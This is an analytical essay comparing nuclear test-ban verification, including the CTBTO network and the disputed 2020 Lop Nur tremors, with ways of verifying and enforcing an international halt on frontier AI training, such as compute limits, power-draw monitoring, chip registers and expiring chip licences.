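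The argument resumed in Washington three years later, and in October 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48. Opponents said that other countries could hide small tests and that the United States might need tests to keep its own weapons reliable. The monitoring network was far from finished at the time. It has improved greatly since, but the Senate has not voted again, so detection was probably never the only objection.

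### A network for a treaty not in force

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. The CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026) reports 179 ratifications, but nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it was matching the American position. It remained a signatory and continued to host monitoring stations.

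The International Monitoring System is closer than anything else rivals built during or just after the Cold War to the infrastructure that a standby halt arrangement would need. Governments chose the sites, pay for the equipment and receive the data, for a treaty that may never enter into force. The system uses other sensors as well as seismometers, because an explosion in the air or the sea leaves other traces. The figures below are CTBTO figures for the network at the end of 2025.

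| Type of station | What it records | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Ground motion, sent continuously | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | Ground motion, sent on request | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound waves in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low-pitched sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases | 80 | 73 |

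Sixteen laboratories support the 321 stations, for a total of 337 facilities. NAN's *CTBTO calls for global commitment to end nuclear-ban testing* gives a more recent count, with 309 of them certified.

According to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026), the network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. It detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, and it can often detect smaller explosions. The National Research Council calculated that in 2007 the primary seismic stations alone had a 90% chance of detecting a magnitude 3.8 event anywhere in the world. That corresponds to an explosion of 220 tons in regions where seismic waves travel well and 560 tons elsewhere. In Asia, Europe and North Africa, the figures were 90 and 220 tons. Detecting an event doesn't prove that it was nuclear. At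 such low yields, proof would probably require radioactive debris or a visit to the site.

The network's data centre in Vienna locates events and filters out those that are clearly earthquakes, and the treaty leaves each government to decide whether any of the rest was a nuclear test. The United States has better instruments of its own, but the National Research Council points out that Washington often can't show others the results without revealing secrets. The shared network gives governments a common set of measurements to argue from. An AI monitoring body could divide the work the same way, with neutral staff publishing their measurements and governments drawing the conclusions.

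Building the network took a long time, even though the treaty listed the sites. It had three certified stations in October 2000 and 264 in February 2011. Some of the equipment is now wearing out, and the CTBTO warns that it can't delay replacements indefinitely. Member governments nevertheless froze the organisation's budget in nominal terms for 2026 and 2027. Only 50 of the 89 host countries have signed formal agreements on the stations, which affect practical matters such as whether spare parts can be imported duty-free.

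The data are useful even when nobody tests a weapon. Governments use them to monitor earthquakes and issue tsunami warnings, and researchers have used them to study whale migration. These uses give countries with no interest in nuclear weapons a reason to keep the stations running.

### Two tremors near Lop Nur

In October 2025, President Trump reopened the question of testing by ordering the Pentagon to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein 2025) pointed out that the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, tests nuclear weapons, and that later statements by senior officials left unclear whether Trump meant explosions or missile launches. For *Experts*, Losey (2025) consulted specialists who agreed that a full American test would lead other countries to test as well and help them catch up.

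The administration explained this more fully in February 2026. In *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, DiNanno (2026), the State Department's senior arms control official, told the disarmament conference in Geneva that Trump had been referring to secret Russian and Chinese tests. He accused China of preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons and of using decoupling to hide its explosions, one of which he dated to 22 June 2020.

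On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, claimed that the Makanchi station in Kazakhstan had recorded a "probable explosion" of magnitude 2.75 at Lop Nur, China's test site (VCDNP 2026). The station belongs to the International Monitoring System (Liang, Kimball and Flatoff, *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*). The United States was therefore basing its case partly on data that the network shares with China and every other member.

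For events below magnitude 4, the National Research Council sets B in the formula at 1 instead of 0.75, and it treats Lop Nur like eastern Kazakhstan, with A at 4.45. Subtracting 4.45 from the magnitude of 2.75 gives a logarithm of −1.7, so an explosion in close contact with the rock would have had a yield of about 0.02 kilotons, or 20 tons, far below the network's limit of 500 tons. The yield could have been larger if China had muffled the explosion. A 200-ton test would have needed a chamber that weakened the signal about tenfold.

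Floyd, who heads the organisation in Vienna, had responded to the first accusation by saying that the network detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on that date. After Yeaw spoke, Floyd (2026) reported two very small seismic events, twelve seconds apart, and said that nobody could determine their cause with confidence from these data alone. The two statements are compatible because the events were too faint to interpret.

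Other evidence has not settled the matter. Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake?* reproduces an account that says closely spaced jolts can come from an explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity, or from earthquakes. Floyd's coordinates for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart, which would rule out a collapsing cavity if they were accurate, but locations for such weak signals can be badly wrong. The blog post *U.S. Discloses Fresh Seismic Evidence Alleging China's Secret 2020 Nuclear Test* (2026) reports that Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic institute, thought the ratio of the waves resembled an explosion's. Dando cautioned that only one station had recorded the weak signal, so a natural event remained possible. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive in pictures of the site.

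China denied the charge. According to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), the Chinese ambassador in Vienna cited Floyd's first statement in rebuttal. That statement doesn't disprove the charge, because a network that can identify explosions of 500 tonnes could still miss a much smaller one. The American evidence made public so far is also too weak to establish that a test took place. Unlike the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit, this one can't be resolved by correcting a formula, because there may be too little seismic signal to analyze.

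On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada and recorded the results with seismometers, low-frequency sound sensors and gas samplers. NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, said that the main purpose was to get better at detecting decoupled tests. *В США провели испытание по обнаружению ядерных взрывов* (Алешин, 2026) reports that Russia has promised countermeasures if the United States or another party to the treaty tests a weapon.

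An inspection soon after the event might have settled what happened near Lop Nur. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty allows inspectors to search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, where they could look for radioactive gases that seep out of the ground for weeks or months after an underground explosion. But no government can request an inspection until the treaty is in force, as Floyd noted in both of his February statements. Until then, inspectors can only practise, although the sensors have already operated for more than two decades.

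A nuclear test verification exercise took place in Namibia from 10 October to 20 November 2026, with about 250 participants and 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). Floyd told the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), that one team played the inspectors while others played the inspected country and the governments that had requested the inspection. Russian experts took part. Even with the treaty in force, 30 of the 51 members of its executive council would have to vote for an inspection before it could go ahead.

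Washington and Beijing could arrange visits without waiting for the treaty. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that the Trump administration is pressing China for such an exchange. The joint measurements of 1988 are a precedent, although US-Soviet relations were improving quickly at the time.

Designers of a standby halt arrangement for AI will face the same choice about when inspections may begin. If inspectors have to wait for a decision to halt, governments will have no agreed way to investigate suspicions beforehand, and those suspicions could prevent the decision. Allowing inspections from the start would avoid this problem but make the arrangement much harder to sign. Governments have accepted seismometers on their soil for a treaty that doesn't yet bind them, but they have not accepted inspectors on those terms.

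## Can a halt in AI training be seen from outside?

An underground nuclear test is over in moments and produces seismic waves that foreign seismometers record. Training a frontier AI model takes weeks or months of computing inside a building. A rival government can see the building and may be able to learn how many chips went in, how much power they draw and how much heat they give off, but none of these signs shows what the chips are computing.

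Late discovery would also matter more for an AI halt than for a nuclear test ban. Seismologists learn of a nuclear test only after it has happened, and governments could accept that because a small secret test gains a state very little. A single completed training run could produce the kind of model a halt is meant to prevent, and its owner could then copy it. Inspectors would therefore have to detect a forbidden run before it finished.

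### Off, serving users, or below a limit

A government taking part in a halt might claim that a data centre on its territory is off, that it is serving users but not training, or that it is training only models below an agreed size.

A complete shutdown is the easiest state to check, because computing uses electricity and gives off heat. Inspectors could cut the power supply, seal the switches and leave cameras behind, without seeing any code. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear plants in a similar way, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's draft of a halt agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats complete shutdown as the reliable fallback when subtler checks fail, since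 an operator can cut the power to every chip in a building from a single point. Infrared images can also reveal a data centre's heat from a distance, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes, so a rival might notice from orbit that a large site had gone cold.

A halt is meant to leave today's AI running, but companies serve customers with the same kinds of chips they use for training. If inspectors could verify only that a site was switched off, governments would have to choose between trusting each other and shutting down commercial AI. A halt that spares commercial use therefore depends on verifying that a busy site is not being used for training.

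The third claim matters if the halt allows small runs, for example to build medical models. Inspectors would then have to measure the total computing used in each run, over weeks and perhaps across several sites.

### How big is a forbidden run?

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them would make training illegal above a set amount of compute, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Inspectors would face very different problems at the two ends of this range.

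An Nvidia H100 running at about 40% of its rated speed performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or roughly 3.5 × 10^19 a day. At that rate, 1,000 chips would need about 29 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. Each chip accounts for between 1 and 1.6 kilowatts once cooling is included, so the whole run would draw one or two megawatts. To reach 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, a developer would need about 290,000 chips and roughly 300 to 450 megawatts. Newer chips do more work for the same power, so these power figures are on the high side for a site built today.

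Satellite images can reliably identify data centres above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100 chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Sites of that size are recognisable because they have the cooling towers or water chillers of a much larger building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. One image classifier they cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones.

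The larger run would therefore need a site about thirty times the smallest size that satellites can reliably find, unless its owner spread the work over many sites. The smaller run could take place in a building that would not attract attention. A site just large enough for satellites to find could finish the smaller run in three days, and the data centre at New Carlisle, with the computing power of 700,000 H100s, could finish it in about an hour.

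A limit of 10^27 FLOP is much easier to police, but it would have allowed every training run known by mid-2026, including Grok 4's. A limit low enough to stop frontier training today applies to runs that are small for the largest data centres.

### The terms of MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 has the lowest limit of the four. Scher and colleagues would ban any new training run above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and a five-hundredth of that used for Grok 4. They would also ban further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025, and developers have released many of them openly, so nobody can recall those. The lower limit on further training is meant to stop people from improving existing models much.

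Developers would have to report any training run above 10^22 FLOP in advance, hand over the training code and give inspectors supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission.

The draft would also require each country, within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities and submit a register of those clusters. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available and how they are connected. Governments would update it at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, as long as inspectors could monitor them.

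Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They assume faster, less precise arithmetic than the example above. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could do small runs, but a forbidden run would be impractically slow.

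If inspectors can't establish what declared chips are doing, MIRI's draft requires the owner to switch them off and inspectors to keep checking that they stay off. The draft therefore relies on the easiest of the three claims whenever inspectors can't verify the second.

The 120-day schedule looks optimistic. Scher and colleagues think governments could locate the large data centres in days or weeks, but they admit that consolidating the chips could take longer because some would need new buildings. The test-ban network took far longer to build. Starting a register of chips before any decision to halt would remove much of this difficulty and commit members to far less than the rest of the draft.

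### A limit that weakens each year

A 150-kiloton explosion released as much energy in 1990 as in 1974, but a fixed FLOP limit allows more capability over time because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a run of 10^24 FLOP can achieve as much as a run of 10^24 × g^t FLOP could at the starting date.

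Estimates of g vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6, and Scher and colleagues use 3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines models' estimated capabilities with their training compute, gives a central estimate of 6. The highest estimate, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, comes from tracking the least training compute any model has needed so far to reach each level of capability, and it depends partly on subjective weights.

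| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source | What 10^24 FLOP is worth after two years | Years until 10^24 FLOP is worth 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 4 × 10^24 | 10 |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 9 × 10^24 | 6.3 |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 3.6 × 10^25 | 3.9 |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 3.6 × 10^27 | 1.7 |

After four years at the middle rate of sixfold a year, MIRI's limit would permit models as capable as those that took 10^27 FLOP to train when the halt began. The rule on undeclared clusters would also weaken, because after two years at that rate, 16 H100s could do in three weeks what would have taken them two years at the start of the halt.

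All of these rates are uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates nearly tenfold, and that much of the gain may come from better training data. The gains also seem to depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the improvement for very small runs could be only 20-fold, compared with a published estimate of 22,000-fold over ten years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes nearly all of a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 to changes that help more at larger scales. This dependence on scale is reassuring about home computers, but less so about runs near 10^24 FLOP, which are large enough to benefit from most of the improvements.

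The parties could lower the limit every year to compensate. But each cut would bring smaller sites within the rules, and satellites miss small sites. MIRI proposes restricting research into more efficient training as well. A halt would probably slow this research anyway, since developers could no longer test ideas in very large runs, but a ban on it would be hard to enforce. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that inspectors who monitor declared chips can't rule out progress in a secret data centre. Efficiency can also improve suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold on its own.

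### What inspectors could do now

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways of checking what a country does with its chips. The three technical methods are security features inside the chips, devices that tap the cables between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The three that rely on people are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. Baker and colleagues think the methods that rely on people could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical ones until engineers have done much more work on them.

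Inspectors could also start visiting data centres at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that they count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Most of the other methods it examines need years of research first, but it argues that physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, if an inspector can walk up to a rack of chips, the chips don't need to report their location securely over the internet.

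Access could also help inspectors check the harder claim, that a site is serving users but not training. In a large training run, the chips must constantly exchange huge amounts of data to keep their copies of the model in step. A chatbot's answers are text, which needs very little bandwidth. Inspectors could therefore leave fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but allow only a slow one between that group and anything outside it. The group could still answer questions but would be of little use in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. The method will become less reliable if developers learn to train large models with less communication.

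All of this depends on a government admitting foreign inspectors. Even an inspector who only counts chips and slows cables may learn things the owner would rather keep private.

### Listening to the power supply

A sensor on a power cable is the nearest thing AI has to a seismometer, and researchers made quick progress with such sensors in the autumn of 2026. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second traces. Their software distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training came when the chip updated the model's internal numbers. They also tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. A detector prepared for other disguises caught at least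 99% of the training under three of them.

A detector that learns from known ways of hiding training may miss new ones. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that avoids this problem by recording only what permitted work looks like on a chip and flagging everything else. On the day of the test, the monitor caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in almost nine hours.

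If the operator corrupts the original recording, the monitor can miss hidden training and show no sign that anything is wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to be present when the recording is made, as the American and Soviet teams were for the joint measurements of 1988. Kimpson's experiment used one chip and a very small model, so it is good evidence that the signal exists but weaker evidence about a hall full of machines.

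A single power meter for the whole building would be far more practical than a probe on every chip. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause together to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated this and found that a meter taking two readings a second could detect at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a 1% false alarm rate. Over a full day, it would catch at least 87% of runs that used the best disguise they tried. In small trials, runs using that disguise needed roughly double the compute, or more, for the same result.

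These results are encouraging, but nobody has tested the method at a real site with many chips. The meter detects a regular rhythm, which some other kinds of work also produce, so an alarm would be a reason to send inspectors rather than proof of a violation.

Even reliable evidence that a company has stopped training might not be enough. If a model is good enough at AI research, the company could make progress by running it, without training anything. Inspectors would then need to know what the model was being used for, as well as whether the chips were being used for training, and they would need to see much more to find out. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously have this research ability. That judgement may already be out of date, because less than a year later employees of the leading companies were asking for tools to pace automated AI development.

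### Measuring the amount

To check that a run is below a limit, inspectors must turn a physical reading into a number of operations. The relation looks simple:

energy used = (energy per operation × number of operations) + overhead

An inspector with a meter knows only the total electricity use. That total includes overhead such as cooling and idle machines. The energy per operation depends on the kind of arithmetic, the data and the chip's voltage, and the operator can change all three.

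In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden computing this uncertainty allows, as a share of what the machine could do if it spent all its time on the declared kind of work. On Nvidia A100 chips, a power reading alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of that capacity in the worst case. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster kind of arithmetic. A schedule they built to match honest energy use hid at least 41%. Strict extra conditions, including the right to repeat the declared work while watching how the chips ran, reduced the worst case to about 6%.

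If the 6% share applied to a site as large as New Carlisle, it would leave enough spare capacity to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 17 hours, while a run of 10^27 FLOP would take nearly two years. Power readings with good access could therefore be enough to verify a high limit at the largest sites, but not one as low as MIRI's.

The yield dispute of the 1980s was easier in this respect because the Soviet Union couldn't change the rock between Semipalatinsk and the foreign stations, whereas an AI operator can change the conversion from one day to the next. The right correction for the rock stayed the same, and seismologists eventually found it with better data.

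### Checking the declared work

Inspectors can get around part of this problem by checking the operator's own records. The operator logs every job its chips run, and inspectors rerun a random sample of them to see whether the results match. They then add up the verified chip time and check whether the unexplained remainder would be enough for a forbidden training run.

Random sampling is an efficient way to detect false records. If a fraction p of the records is false, a random sample of k records will include at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. When one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 gives a 96% chance of finding a false one, however many records there are. This calculation comes from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026).

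The hard part is finding somewhere to repeat the jobs. The operator's government must trust the computers used for checking not to leak its companies' models, and the inspectors must trust that the operator hasn't rigged those computers. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order".

Cankaya and colleagues designed a device that would at least make the records hard to falsify. It would sit on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and compute a short fingerprint of all the data passing in either direction. Inspectors would receive only the fingerprints. If they later asked for the data behind a fingerprint, the operator would have to produce matching data, which would be checked in a secure facility. Passive splitters in the optical fibre would let the operator confirm that only fingerprints were going to the inspectors, so neither side would have to trust a processor the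 other had supplied.

The device would make it hard to get the results of hidden training out of the building, provided someone also watched for other ways out, but it would not prevent the training itself. Cankaya and colleagues have so far published only a specification. They expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, which would make it a cheap first step for a government that wants to prepare for a halt.

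The most ambitious proposals put the monitor inside the chip. H100s already count their own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and the chip's owner can access them through software. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness and found that the ones treaties would need most, such as secure counters and cryptographic proof of what a chip has trained, are the least mature. Secure counters might take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread through the world's data centres. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about adding a secure processor alongside existing chips, which they think engineers could design and test in under two years. On either estimate, a government that wanted to halt AI in 2027 would have to rely mainly on people, cameras and simple meters.

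### Chips that nobody declared

Even perfect monitoring of declared sites would not reveal hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million are traceable to the company that owns them. The remaining 4.5 million include 1.12 million attributed to China. Further work could trace many of the rest, but Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips might remain unaccounted for.

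Anything close to a million chips in one place would be hard to hide, but Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. A site at the top of that range would need about 290 days to reach 10^27 FLOP but could reach 10^24 in seven hours. Their estimates rest on public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

The best protection against hidden sites is to track chips from the factory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that this supply chain is narrower than the one for nuclear technology. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three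 manufacturers, while each sensitive item on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59.

This is an advantage over the early test-ban talks, when nobody could count what a state would need to break the agreement. The advantage may not last, because China is developing its own supply chain. Tracking new chips also doesn't cover those already sold, and their number grows every year without a register. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state-run sites probably don't exist yet, but that this could change as governments come to see AI as a source of power.

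### A measurement that rivals can check for themselves

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) doubt that the nuclear precedents carry over to AI. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, they argue that arms control has relied on physical measurements that trained experts can validate independently, and that AI has no equivalent. They cite the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which looked identical from outside. The 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told the two apart with a detector that measured neutrons from their warheads.

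Fujimoto and Benz are concerned with whether an AI system will turn out to be harmful, which no instrument can determine today. Determining whether chips are training is much simpler. It resembles the problem of the two missiles, because the same equipment may be doing something permitted or something forbidden, and a physical signal can help to distinguish them. The experiments with power supplies suggest that such a signal exists. Fujimoto and Benz's objection is therefore weaker against a halt than against rules about which AI systems are safe.

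It still has some force, because seismic monitoring was independent in a way that none of the AI methods is. The United States could record Soviet tests from other countries and interpret the results with its own experts. A probe has to be attached to the rival's power supply, and inspectors need the rival's help to learn what permitted work looks like. A government could probably tell from satellites alone that a very large data centre had shut down. To learn that a data centre still in operation had stopped training, it would need instruments or people inside, which only the other government could allow.

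## Can a means of stopping AI stand unused without favouring one side?

Inspectors who discover a forbidden training run still need someone to stop it. None of the three Cold War arrangements let one superpower stop the other. Some proposals for AI would give foreign governments that power, in the hope that they would never have to use it.

### Chips that need permission to keep running

The usual proposal is a chip licence that expires. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes such licences as cryptographic keys that work like temporary passwords. Each key unlocks a chip for a set amount of computation. Once that amount is used up, the chip shuts down or slows until its operator obtains another key.

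Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, suggested doing this with firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. Some existing chips, apparently including Nvidia's H100, could support it within about a year, but someone who could physically tamper with the chips might defeat it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposed building thousands of copies of the lock into the circuits of each future chip. Each copy, a small "security block", controls an essential function, such as routing data, and works in four steps.

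1. The block generates a long random number, which the operator sends to the licensing authority.
2. The authority uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid for that number only.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into it at the factory, and adds to its allowance of operations.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip.

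An old licence cannot be reused because the random number changes every time, and the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. Ten thousand blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an H100, and a cheat would have to disable most of them without breaking the chip. Petrie chose a lock that closes by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet.

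Nobody can build such blocks into the millions of chips already in use, so those chips would need the weaker firmware lock or some other retrofit. Scher and colleagues think secure controls inside chips need another two to five years of development, and that retrofitting old chips might take one or two more if governments were already tracking them. The Center for a New American Security, whose 2024 proposal Axios describes, adds that countries would have to coordinate so that every cutting-edge chip had the lock. Otherwise buyers could avoid it by choosing a different chip.

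### Who holds the keys

Whoever signs the licences can stop the chips by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe two ways for states to share that power, with opposite effects. The first would let each bloc disable much of the others' computing power. Under the second, a signature from any one of several major states would be enough to keep a chip running, so stopping it would require all of them to refuse.

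Suppose five states hold keys, and each has a 5% chance in a given year of withholding its signature for a bad reason, such as a false alarm or a trade dispute. If they decide independently, the number of signatures required makes a large difference.

| Signatures needed to run a chip | Who can stop it | Chance of an unjustified stop in a year |
|---|---|---|
| All five | Any one state | 23% |
| Any three | Any three states together | 0.1% |
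| Any one | Only all five together | About 1 in 3 million |

The 5% is only illustrative, and real governments would influence one another. But the rule that best prevents unjustified stops cannot stop a key holder that is determined to continue, because it could go on signing licences for its own chips. If an arrangement can stop a great power against its will, others can use it to coerce that power.

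The compromise of requiring three signatures would make the switch's neutrality depend on the states' alliances at the time. A country with two dependable allies among the five could always license its own chips and block everyone else's.

### The terms in MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues left shared licences out of their draft agreement, as well as "mutual killswitches" that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chip clusters. They mention both as options for governments worried about countries withdrawing. The draft does allow remote deactivation as a possible verification tool, so that its governing council could disable chips whose use nobody can verify. It would also gather chips at declared sites, partly to make them easier to disable if a country kept violating the agreement.

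A government that suspects a violation would first ask for an explanation. The accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If the council then found a violation, it could order more monitoring, demand that the country give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, sanctions and similar measures would come first.

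The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and would act only by consensus, so either could block an order to disable its own chips. Any member state could still take Protective Actions on its own if it had credible evidence and explained its targets and what would make it stop. The others would promise not to retaliate against a justified attack. Between the two strongest members, the draft therefore relies on the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect anyway, but adds some rules. The council's power to disable chips would work mainly against other countries, because they would have no veto unless the council admitted them.

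### What could go wrong with a switch

Coercion is the most obvious danger. A country whose chips needed foreign signatures could lose the AI in its banks and hospitals during a quarrel about something else. Aarne and Petrie suggest making some permissions permanent, so that small clusters would always work and nobody could revoke approval for certain tasks, such as running models already confirmed to be safe. This would suit a halt well, since a halt should leave today's AI running. If a lapsed licence stopped only new training, threatening not to renew it would be much less frightening. But the chip would have to detect training reliably, even when its owner disguised it.

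Someone could also steal the keys and issue unlimited licences, or destroy them and leave every chip permanently locked. Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use the keys, and using different keys for each batch of chips. Encrypted backups in several countries would protect against destruction. These precautions also affect the balance among the key holders. Requiring more signatures makes theft harder but gives each holder more power to block the keys' use. If any one signature is enough, a thief needs to steal only from the government that guards its key least carefully.

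A network failure could stop chips by accident. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, which would leave time to restore contact by satellite or to carry licences to the site on a storage device. But a deliberate halt would also have to wait for the existing licences to expire. A site with the computing power of 700,000 H100s performs about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP in a week, or 170 times the limit in MIRI's draft. A licence long enough to cover a week's outage would therefore also allow a forbidden run, unless it had other conditions.

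False alarms about a rival's conduct are harder to guard against, because the evidence may be as ambiguous as the two tremors near Lop Nur. MIRI's draft allows five days for an answer, which is a partial safeguard. Being able to undo a mistake matters more. When a licence lapses, the owner loses some days of work, whereas a permanent kill switch could ruin a $35 billion data centre.

A government would also worry about a chip-licensing mechanism designed by a rival bloc. Aarne and Petrie warn that the designer might leave flaws that let it restrict the other side's chips in unexpected ways. They prefer a jointly reviewed design, with inspectors in the factories and detailed tests of about one finished device in a thousand. At that rate, testers would have a 63% chance of examining at least one of 1,000 altered devices and would almost certainly examine at least one of 10,000, but they would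 still have to recognise the flaw.

The last danger is that a register of chip clusters would help saboteurs and people choosing missile targets as well as inspectors. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, let the inspected country approve the members of special inspection teams, and forbid inspectors who review training runs to take data away. But they would also have the agreement's technical body pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments, so other members would be disclosing their sites to the two countries best able to attack them.

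### What each side would be giving up

A halt would affect the United States and China differently because they start from different positions. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, concluded that the gap had closed almost completely. Both findings can be true because Epoch AI measures how many months it takes to catch up, while the Stanford report compares the quality of the models, and a delay of a few months can amount to a small difference in test scores.

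The American advantage in hardware is clearer. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Even if nobody trained new models, these companies could keep running today's models on a scale that no Chinese company could match.

Each government could therefore argue that a halt favours the other. China would have to stop while behind and with fewer chips. The United States would give up the chance to extend its lead, and Scher and colleagues list ceding that lead among the drawbacks of their plan. Both would also worry about countries that stay out. MIRI acknowledges the objection that governments won't give up an advantage if a less careful country could then overtake them. In response, it proposes denying chips to countries that stay out and offering those that join the use of supervised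 data centres.

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to argue that an agreement could last. Suppose that each side values winning the race at one and a half times the present balance of power, and that whoever breaks the agreement first has at most a 75% chance of winning. They find that a 10% risk of catastrophe during the race could be enough to make both sides prefer the agreement. A rough version of the calculation, which counts both losing and catastrophe as zero, gives the risk at which a government would be indifferent:

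risk = 1 − 1 / (chance of winning × value of winning)

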